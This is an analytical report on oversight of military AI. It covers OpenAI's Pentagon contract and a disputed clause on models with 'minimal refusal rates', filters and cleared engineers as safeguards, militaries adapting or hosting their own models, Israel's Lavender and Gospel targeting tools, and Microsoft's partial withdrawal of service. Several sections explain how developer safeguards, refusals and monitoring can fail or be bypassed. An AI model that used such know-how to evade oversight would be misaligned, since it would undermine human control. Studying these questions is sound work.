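One unredacted passage caused an argument. A version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national-security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) sets out the dispute over whether OpenAI accepted this:

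- OpenAI says the department proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it.
- A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003.
- The government's lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version.
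- A department spokesman says the phrase is in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it.

The contract update of 27 February has a section under the same "Mission Models" heading, but the government redacted all of its text. The records therefore show that the department wanted a model that rarely refuses requests, but not whether it got one. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true. An army has good reason to want a low refusal rate, since a model that refuses ordinary military questions is no use to it. The low rate would matter if it came from removing the refusals that protect OpenAI's red lines, and the redacted section is where a reader would look for evidence of that.

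### Who could detect a breach, and do something about it

The published and reported terms suggest the following answers for the main promises.

| Promise | Who could notice a breach | Who could act | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where policy requires human control | The department; OpenAI engineers if they work on that system | OpenAI | A filter might block it; otherwise termination |
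| OpenAI: no deliberate surveillance of Americans | The department; OpenAI's filters if a request reveals its purpose | OpenAI | A filter might block it; otherwise termination |
| OpenAI: cloud only | OpenAI, which would have to supply the model for other devices | OpenAI | Refusal to supply |
| OpenAI: no use by intelligence agencies | OpenAI, if it controls the accounts | OpenAI | Refusal of access, if the term is binding |
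| Google: no autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The department; Google if it can see the traffic | Google, without a veto | Protest; no reported power to block |

The cloud-only term is the firmest of these promises because the department would normally need OpenAI's help to break it. Enforcing the promises about use depends on cleared engineers, filters and the right to terminate the contract.

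OpenAI says it will have security-cleared engineers working with the department and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It does not say whether they see every query, a sample, or only the projects they are helping with. An engineer working beside the users could notice things that no filter would catch. But these engineers are there to make the system work rather than inspect it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The engineers' clearances also stop them from describing classified misuse to the public.

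OpenAI says it will run and update classifiers, programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, so that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman thinks this may be the deal's most meaningful protection, because a classifier can stop a forbidden use as it happens. In March, though, Fortune described the technical systems as something OpenAI still planned to build.

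Even a working filter cannot easily detect when a request serves an autonomous weapon. An officer might ask a model to rank twelve vehicles by the threat they pose. The request looks the same whether the ranking goes to another officer or straight to a launcher, so the filter would need information about what the model is connected to. If the filter blocked a lawful request, the company would have to justify the block to a customer whose contract allows all lawful uses. Altman has said he hopes the government will work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the filters depend on the department's tolerance.

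Anthropic's experience is another reason for caution. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, confidently stated in the spring that Anthropic's classified service had filters that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The California court later found both claims wrong. OpenAI may have secured better access, but no independent party has confirmed it.

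The last safeguard, termination, is also the weakest. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened. A supplier may also be unable to leave in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it during the Iran campaign. And with eight suppliers under contract, losing any one of them would affect the department much less than losing Anthropic did.

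A lawsuit would probably not help much either. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. OpenAI's classified deal updates its 2025 prototype agreement, and is probably an Other Transaction because Anthropic's equivalent was one. Other Transactions are flexible agreements outside the main federal contracting rules. The law on contract disputes doesn't cover them, and each side has only the remedies it negotiated. Even if OpenAI could claim damages, it would struggle to show a financial loss from a misuse that the department had paid for.

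### Contracts as a substitute for rules

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" and thinks it cannot govern surveillance or autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can rewrite it without public debate. The government usually acts on its own reading of the law, and the supplier argues afterwards. She wants Congress and the courts to decide the rules for both surveillance and autonomous weapons.

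The main advantage of contracts is speed. OpenAI and the department tightened the surveillance terms within days of a public outcry, and legislatures do not pass statutes that fast. Contracts can also shape a system while engineers are still building it, whereas a legal review of a finished weapon determines whether it is lawful to use. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that governments should use their buying power to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements.

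This is a good argument if the buyer wants limits, but Hegseth's memo uses the same buying power to remove them. The department's terms can become de facto rules well beyond the military, as Axios notes in *AI policy's new power center* (2026). The agency that handles much civilian purchasing has already drafted a clause against AI systems that refuse work because of a supplier's own policies.

The speed of contracts is therefore a reason to use them until Congress acts, but a weak reason to rely on them afterwards. A statute could impose the same limits on the department whichever company supplied the model. When each company negotiates its own contract, the department can give sensitive work to the one that asks for the fewest limits. Altman told his staff to expect at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the department, "We'll do whatever you want."

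## Military AI run on models the government holds

The Department of Defense's new contracts give suppliers little say over how it uses their models, but the suppliers still own them. Suppliers would not own a government-held model, and the department could change it without asking anyone. So far the department has mostly installed commercial models on secure computers, although in the spring of 2026 it seemed about to build a model of its own.

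### What the department has installed

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments". He did not say that the government would own the models. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) mentioned efforts to install a different model, although it opened by saying that the department was working "to develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools, which sounds like a plan to train its own. The candidates were OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, according to Curry's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* (2026).

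Hosting a model means running an already trained model on computers that meet the government's security rules. Adapting it means training it further on new examples, which changes its parameters. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and needs far more data and computing power than adapting. Only a military that trains from scratch replaces the original developer altogether.

The department has made the most progress on hosting. The models on GenAI.mil are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The suppliers that signed up in May are cleared for classified networks, according to Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks* (2026). By the summer, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (programs in which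 a model carries out a task in several steps). Edwards reports in *Cameron Stanley* (2026) that Stanley described the strategy as "commercial-first".

Much of the unclassified work is mundane. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) cites a source who said people would use the models to make PowerPoint slides a little faster.

A secure environment may also belong partly to a company. OpenAI sells its services to government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for both classified and unclassified work, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. A few infrastructure companies specialise in running commercial models on secret data. The founder of one, Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that this was probably a $2 billion market.

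Adapting models on classified data was still a plan in March, and no public source confirms that it has begun. There is also no public sign that the department is training a large general model from scratch. OpenAI says it keeps its hosted models in the cloud and runs its own filters on them, so the government does not hold those models.

The most likely way for a government to hold its own model is to use an open-weight one. In December 2026 the software company Salesforce launched Missionforce Foundry, a platform on which agencies can train and adapt models, including open-weight ones, on networks with no outside connection. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) repeats the company's claim that agencies would own the resulting parameters. An agency that bought the platform would not need an AI developer's consent to change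 its model, but it would rely on Salesforce for the tools.

### How a developer hands over control

Suppose a company supplies a model that finds air-defence radars in satellite photographs, on condition that an analyst checks every result. A few years later, the military wants the model's output to trigger a missile launch without that check. Whether the company would hear about this, or could object, depends on how much of its work it has handed over.

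The company first delivers the model's parameters as files, which the military copies to its own servers. After that, the company can no longer monitor the traffic or close the account. The contract still requires the analyst's check, and any refusals trained into the model still work. The company would learn of a change in use only if somebody told it, perhaps while asking for technical help.

The military then adapts the model. Under the department's plan, a copy of a company's model would train on classified data in an accredited data centre. The department would still own the data, and company staff would rarely get access to it, and only with a security clearance. The first trials would use unclassified material such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relied on an MIT Technology Review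 report. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the training could help the model give better answers about situations that resemble past ones the public has never heard of.

Adapting a model can weaken its trained refusals, even if nobody intends that. It also makes the company's safety tests out of date, because they were run on the model before the change. Since training on classified intelligence reports would embed them in the model's parameters, the adapted model would presumably be classified too. The company couldn't take a copy away to examine, and an outside tester would need a clearance. Only the few company employees with access might notice a new use, and they couldn't tell most of their colleagues.

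Next the military builds its own tests, which means collecting photographs with known answers and deciding how many missed radars or false alarms are acceptable. It then no longer needs the company's opinion on whether a model is fit for a task, and it can compare competing models on equal terms. Company engineers who help write the tests may learn a lot about the intended use. For example, a test of how the model performs with no analyst would strongly suggest that the military plans to use it that way. The engineers don't get this information when the military writes its tests alone.

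The department may not have reached this stage. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) ask whether it can evaluate AI systems before deploying them, and note Project Maven's claim to have sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in one day.

Once the department trains its own staff, it no longer needs the company's engineers. Those engineers can then no longer witness the work or delay it by refusing to do it. This training has already begun. Vincent shows a department team training sailors in Hawaii in July 2026 to build AI agents.

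Staff also have to relearn the work whenever the model changes. Michael, the department's technology chief, expected little disruption from replacing Claude because the workflows were very similar, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that she worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, in the early stages of a switch. Users would look for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones. Both could be right, because two models can fit the same workflow and fail in different ways.

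Finally, the company leaves and can no longer withhold the next version of its model. Some of its contract terms may survive as a licence, but it could not sue over the missile launcher without first finding out about it, most likely from a journalist, if at all.

A military could take every step in this handover in good faith. A careful one would want to test its own models and train its own engineers even if it never intended to remove the analyst.

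### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, offer a theory of this kind of independence. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authoritative control over six elements of a decision that AI supports:

- policy, meaning which outputs may inform which actions;
- routing, or which model, backup or reviewer handles a task;
- version, which covers when to freeze, replace or restore a model;
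- constraint, meaning what the system refuses and when it refers a case to someone senior;
- audit, or the records that allow people to reconstruct what happened;
- action, meaning final approval, especially where the result may be lethal.

Under this definition, a military could have an officer approve every strike and still lack decision sovereignty if a supplier's model determined which options the officer saw.

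Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can influence military decisions. It can put restrictions into the model or the terms of service ("policy injection"), change the model's behaviour through an update ("version drift"), or suspend, narrow or reprice access ("withdrawal leverage"). It may be the only party that knows why a model refused a request ("audit asymmetry"). Military staff may also gradually come to expect only what the dominant product allows ("normative drift through convenience").

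The first three routes are the same powers that let a developer act as a check: usage limits, trained refusals, control of updates and withdrawal of service. Wei and Shu treat them as threats even when the supplier means no harm.

Their remedy is a six-layer design. In the radar example, the photograph would enter through an input layer that labels its source and reliability. In the second layer, one or more models would analyse it. The third, which the state controls, would select the model and handle cases where it was uncertain or unavailable. The fourth would apply the military's own rules and call for human review, and the fifth would block any consequential action based only on a model's output. The last would record the model version, the prompts, the human interventions and the outcome, so that staff could investigate a failure or return to an earlier version.

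The models in this design all deliver results in a common format, so the military can swap one supplier's model for another's without rewriting its rules. Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. They think it matters less who owns the models than who owns the layers around them. By that standard the department is only partly sovereign, because it replaced Claude inside the Maven Smart System but Palantir owns the system.

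Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. They withhold the internal mechanisms of their design, the Energetic Paradigm, and leave it to future research to measure how well a military could replace a supplier and how complete its audit records would be.

Even a working version would leave an oversight problem, because the state would own both the system and the layer that audits it. The fifth layer would block the missile launch in the radar example, but the military that wrote the rule could delete it and would keep the record of the deletion. The design protects a state from its suppliers, but it would protect others from the state only if an outside body could read the records and act on them. Those records would contain far more than Anthropic could see of how the department used Claude.

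### Checks that depend on a company

Many of the existing checks on AI apply to companies. They weaken or disappear when a military adapts a model or trains its own.

| Check | Who it applies to | What happens with an in-house military model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | A supplier's customers | No outside supplier writes one |
| Published safety report | The company that releases a model | Covers the model before adaptation, at most |
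| Outside evaluation | Companies that give testers access | Needs the military's permission and cleared testers |
| State audit laws | Companies | Cannot normally bind a federal department |
| Federal review of new models | Leading developers | Exempts open models |
| White House documentation rules | Vendors to federal agencies | Do not apply to national-security systems |
| Evaluation under section 6602 | US intelligence agencies | Continues, but the agency evaluates itself |

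The first three checks lapse even if no law exempts the military from them, because they rely largely on a company's own decisions. A military could also publish a usage policy or invite outside testers, but it would have no customers or competitors expecting it to.

State governments can put more pressure on a company than on the department. In October 2026 OpenAI told California's governor that it supported annual independent audits, and in November the state's attorney general sued it over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast. Illinois also has a measure on audits of AI developers, SB 315. Neither state could do much about a model the department built itself, because under the US Constitution a state generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent. A state law might still reach a company that trained a model before delivering it, depending on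 how the law defines a developer and what it exempts.

In August the Trump administration told leading developers that the government would review new models for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into classified systems. Open models, which users can customise, are exempt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of a New York Times article. An executive from a company briefed on the policy objected that open models can be just as dangerous. Under the exemption, a military could build on an open-weight model that no federal reviewer had examined.

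The White House documentation rules concern what the administration calls "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. The department's guidance on them lets officials demand a vendor's usage policy and model documentation, and gives the vendor 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The White House memo behind the guidance excludes national-security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Because the rules were not written for weapons, losing them would matter little for autonomous weapons.

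New proposals also tend to focus on companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. If the department trained a model itself, there would be no such contractor to report on it.

Section 6602 of the annual defence policy bill shows that legislators can avoid this problem. It requires the heads of intelligence agencies to evaluate both the AI their agencies develop and the AI they buy for safety and lawfulness, among other things. Tech Policy Press calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance. But the duty still applies when an agency stops buying AI and builds its own, and Congress could word an outside evaluator's mandate the same way.

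### Whether public ownership would make inspection easier

Toh and Mullins think renting is the greater danger to oversight. They trace the problem to the late 1970s, when the government began to give up its capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Competition was supposed to make technology cheaper, but the defence industry consolidated and costs did not fall.

They would rebuild public capacity starting with the data systems that models learn from, and would accept the inefficiency and upfront cost. The government could still buy commercial technology. Their strongest point is that a department which has never built or maintained a system will find it hard to tell whether a supplier's account of that system is true.

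Roslyn Layton of the consultancy Strand Consult makes a related argument for open-weight models. She writes in Federal News Network that military AI should be open to scrutiny by operators, auditors and ultimately elected officials. Open-weight models help, she argues, because the government can test them for bias and make them follow its rules of engagement.

She has a good technical case. Nobody can simply read a model's parameters, which are long lists of numbers, but whoever holds them can test the model as often as they like and keep the exact version in use on a given day. If a missile hit a school the model had labelled a radar site, an investigator could show that version the same photograph and see whether it repeated the error. A company that ran the model on its own servers might have replaced it by then, or might refuse to share details it considered trade secrets.

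An investigator would still need the right to see the model and the photograph. The department can give its own staff access, but that makes inspection easier only for people who answer to the department. It also has few people to carry out inspections. In February 2026, its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

That figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In October it published a review of 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, based on a survey of officials who worked on them. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's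 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The GAO's work is good evidence for the public-ownership side because it shows that an outside body can already get useful answers about weapons in development. However, asking officials about a system is a much weaker check than testing it, and the GAO could only make recommendations. The principles come from a memo and are not binding.

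The department's inspector general has the advantage of being inside the organisation. LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in November the office began a large audit of contracts, loans and equity stakes, including deals for drones and AI. The audit will examine whether officials met their legal and ethical obligations when they committed the money. Such an audit could expose corrupt purchases, but it would not show whether a weapon is reliable. It would also have less to examine if the department did more of the work itself.

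Moving the work in-house would also remove a source of disclosure, because a government laboratory that disagreed with the defence secretary would be unlikely to sue him as Anthropic did. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that military AI has had minimal transparency even while companies have supplied much of it. Public ownership could remove trade secrecy as an obstacle to disclosure, but the department could still classify the same information.

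Toh and Mullins are probably right that the government would understand its systems better if it built more of them. Legislators would benefit only if they also had a right of access and security-cleared technical staff to use it.

### How far independence can go

The department is still a long way from doing without commercial models. An official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A military that wants new models this quickly depends on the companies that make them, even if it runs every copy on its own computers.

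The US government also struggles to give up a model that its staff consider the best. In August, despite the ban, the National Security Agency still had permission to use Anthropic's Mythos on an "experimental" basis. It was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could wait.

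Even commercial models can be less useful when hosted on government systems. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of features on GenAI.mil, such as a connection to email, so a better model might not have helped.

Open-weight models would give the department more independence, but they would probably be less capable than closed ones. US experts estimate that China's most advanced models are perhaps six months or less behind America's, and many open models come from Chinese companies. That estimate is only a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models, because it compares countries. The department is unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network, and American open-weight models may lag by more or less than six months. The department would need chips to run any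 of these models, and would probably buy them from Nvidia.

The lag matters much less for autonomous weapons. Software on a drone has to run on a small processor, sometimes without a radio link, and may only need to recognise one type of vehicle. An older or smaller model can be good enough for that. The department also had contracts to train computer-vision models before it planned to train language models on classified data. It could therefore build autonomous weapons without the leading AI companies long before it could do without them for intelligence analysis or planning. A refusal by one of those companies would then restrain autonomous weapons less than those other uses, although autonomous weapons worry people most.

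## Israel's in-house targeting systems and Microsoft's withdrawal of service

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) are closer to technical independence than the US Department of Defense. They built their own targeting software, and their signals-intelligence branch, Unit 8200, reportedly trained its own language model. They rented storage and computing from Microsoft, which cut off some of those services in September 2025, but by then the IDF had little targeting software that an outside company could withdraw.

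### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects that the IDF might attack, while Lavender suggests people. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, describes both as aids for building target profiles, which the military analyses before any strike.

The IDF first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. The software combines separate sets of intelligence data and points an analyst to objects that may have a military link. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army's AI-based targeting centre produced 100 new targets a day during that operation, compared with 50 a year in Gaza previously. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. A former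 officer told the reporters that a person looks over all targets before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them".

The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. Software was only part of the reason for the increase. The sources also described looser rules, set by commanders, on how many civilians a strike could kill.

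Lavender dates from 2020 and gives each person a score for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to a Washington Post report that The Jerusalem Post relayed. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. Somebody has to choose the score above which a person counts as a suspect, and a lower threshold marks more people, probably including more who are wrongly marked.

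In all these accounts, a person formally approved each target, so the Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems. The dispute is over how much of a check that approval provided.

### The figures and the IDF's denials

The best-known figures come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), another investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the material with the Guardian. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks. They said the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Only one officer said how long human approval took: about 20 seconds per target, just long enough to check that the person was a man.

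According to Ynetnews, an IDF intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's output and found it 90% accurate, and the IDF then approved the system for wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked as militants. The true number is uncertain because the published accounts do not give the sample size or explain how the unit determined who was a militant. The IDF also did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

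Other officers may have spent more or less than 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in a little over five working weeks. Checking only that the target is a man would screen out women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but none of the wrongly marked men.

The IDF rejects this account. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one. A longer IDF statement (2024, last updated October 2026) describes the official procedure. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, likewise call the tools a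 "very preliminary" part of targeting, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

Parts of both accounts could be true, because an army can have a strict procedure and ignore it under pressure. But Abraham's sources also said that officers had blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, which the IDF says its rules never allowed. The IDF's denial that it uses prediction is also hard to reconcile with the scores that three people described to the Washington Post. The IDF now says the Gospel cannot generate targets on its own, although in November 2023 its spokesperson credited the system with "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

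Lavender probably ranked people by suspicion, and at least some officers barely checked the results. Only the IDF's own records could show how common that was. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in operational use.

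### A language model built after OpenAI refused access

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the IDF set up a team to adapt such models for intelligence work. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit integrate it into an offline military system, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. The unit then began developing its own language model.

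The team also had a technical problem, because existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Unit 8200 had millions of intercepted conversations in those dialects, and even calls with no intelligence value, such as one telling someone to come outside, were useful for training. One source put the training data at 100 billion words. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described the project in a little-noticed public lecture.

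The project began to progress quickly when the war started and the unit called up reservists who worked on language models at technology companies. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, confirmed its employees had taken part during reserve duty. Google said its employees' reserve service was unconnected to the company. A developer can refuse to sell a model, but it has much less control over how its staff use what they know, especially in a country with compulsory military service.

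OpenAI's refusal may have delayed the project, which made little progress in its first year. The IDF later bought OpenAI's technology through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Unit 8200 was still training its own model in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the unit had put it into service. The model was expected to answer questions about individuals using surveillance material. Sources said smaller language models had already led to more arrests in the West Bank. The IDF declined to answer specific questions, citing their sensitivity, but said professionals oversee any use of such tools through a rigorous process.

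### How Microsoft ended part of its service

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian disclosed that Unit 8200 had been storing large numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* summarises the findings. The unit had its own segregated area of the cloud, and its system reportedly recorded millions of calls a day. According to leaked documents, Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

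Microsoft had announced in May that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It opened a new review on 15 August and announced the result on 25 September. In a message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. He mentioned the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, because its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

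Microsoft never looked at the stored data because, Smith said, it respects its customers' privacy. The review relied instead on the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages. These records could show how much storage the ministry used, but not what the recordings contained or whether anyone had used them to choose a target. Although Microsoft hosted the service, it had to rely on journalists to learn what the ministry was doing.

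The privacy rule should stay, because hospitals and human rights groups also keep confidential files with cloud companies and would not want those companies reading them whenever a newspaper made an allegation. An independent examiner with a court's permission could look at one customer's data without giving the company a general right to look at everyone's.

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services, according to a Guardian excerpt on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the IDF nor Amazon answered the Guardian's questions, and the data's arrival at Amazon has not been confirmed.

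### What changed in 2026

The review had greater consequences for Microsoft's Israeli managers than for the IDF. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of the Israeli sales office, and several other managers had left after an inquiry into the office's defence work. Microsoft's headquarters reportedly suspected that the office had not been open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. If so, the company was partly responsible for its own ignorance, since its salespeople may have known things that its reviewers did not.

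The law firm Covington & Burling then completed the external investigation, again without examining the stored data. Its findings matched those of September, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. The new rules cover security customers worldwide, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026). They could help Microsoft spot a troubling contract earlier, but they give nobody outside the company the right to inspect how a military uses the service.

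The ministry was expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale later in 2026 and had already moved some defence systems to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. Globes reports that Amazon and Google, which run the Israeli government's Nimbus cloud, have agreed to broader security use than Microsoft would accept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says neither company gave a substantive answer when it asked how they were meeting their human rights commitments.

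### Why the withdrawal did not stop the targeting software

Microsoft could close an account, but it could not revoke a licence for Lavender or the Gospel or withhold updates to them, because it had built neither system. It also could not retrain Unit 8200's language model to refuse a request.

Microsoft did have indirect influence over targeting through the data it stored. If officers used the stored calls to identify people to attack, losing the archive would have left them with less to search. Losing the AI services would have had the same effect if the unit used them to transcribe or translate the calls. But a military can copy recordings to another company's servers, and Unit 8200 apparently did so before Microsoft acted. A faster cut-off might have disrupted the surveillance for a while, but Microsoft would have risked punishing a customer over an unverified article.

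Human Rights Watch (2025) called Microsoft's decision an important first step. No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group of current and former Microsoft employees, said in a Verge report republished by TechYes that most of the military contract remained intact. Both judgements are fair. Microsoft was enforcing a rule against mass surveillance and never presented the decision as a limit on air strikes.

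The IDF has kept expanding its own systems. During the 2026 war with Iran, the commander of Matzpen, the IDF's unit for operational data and software, said that headquarters, pilots and soldiers in the field now shared "the same system with the same data", according to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*.

### Who prompted the review

Journalists did the most to start Microsoft's August review. The company announced it in response to the Guardian's article, and Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources "had information we could not access". The Associated Press had already published an investigation in February 2025 into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, as The New Arab notes.

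Employees continued to press Microsoft. Protesters interrupted its developer conference in May 2025 and later occupied Smith's office, and the company dismissed some of those involved. The group described the September decision as coming less than a month after the sit-in. By that timing, the sit-in came after the review began, so it may have influenced the outcome but cannot have prompted the review. The earlier protests may have made Microsoft more willing to open one.

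There is less evidence that investors influenced Microsoft's August decision. JNS mentions that shareholder groups in Europe and the United States pressed the company over its presence in some countries, reportedly including Israel, but does not connect this pressure to the decision.

### Israeli bodies that could examine the systems

Military lawyers are closest to the targeting process. According to Guardian sources cited in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, a legal adviser signed off individual targets before October 2023, but officers then came under pressure to find targets faster. The Military Advocate General heads the lawyers who advise on operations and also decides whether to open criminal investigations, so the office may have to investigate strikes that followed its own advice. The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents, but an inquiry into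 a single strike could easily miss a fault that Lavender repeated across thousands of names.

Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that Israel must investigate suspected war crimes independently, and that failing to do so makes prosecution of its soldiers abroad more likely. That risk gives the military a reason to investigate its own strikes even when no Israeli body requires it to.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies and reports to parliament, is independent of the military and can demand its documents. An audit could compare the written targeting procedure with logs of how long officers spent on each name. The comptroller can recommend changes but cannot order the IDF to stop using a system, and the published report may omit security material.

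Israel's Supreme Court can issue binding orders. Its 2006 judgment on targeted killings required the army to have well-founded information about a person before attacking, and required an independent investigation afterwards. A 20-second approval would be hard to defend under that standard. But somebody would first have to bring a case with enough evidence about a secret system, and the state can ask to show the judges classified material without the other side present.

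The Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the military through its Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee, whose members can question officers in closed session. The Knesset also votes on the defence budget, so it could make funding for a targeting system conditional on an outside test. A governing majority is unlikely to impose that condition in wartime.

In its public description of its safeguards, the IDF mentions only approvals by its own analysts, intelligence officers and commanders. The comptroller or a Knesset committee may have examined Lavender or the Gospel in secret. If either had cleared the systems, the IDF would have had good reason to cite the finding, because its public defence otherwise relies on its own assurances.

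## France's defence AI agency and its ethics committee

The French defence ministry began building its own AI capacity before any supplier had publicly refused it anything. It founded an agency for defence AI in 2024, and in 2025 it opened a classified supercomputer and signed an agreement with Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of language models. The ministry's ethics committee has published opinions on autonomous weapons and military AI. France is a reasonable place to look for an outside check that can work without a developer's help.

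### What AMIAD builds

France's defence AI agency is called AMIAD, short for Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense. Before it existed, different parts of the armed forces ran AI projects to suit their own interests, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). The ministry wanted AMIAD to coordinate these projects and keep France from depending on other powers.

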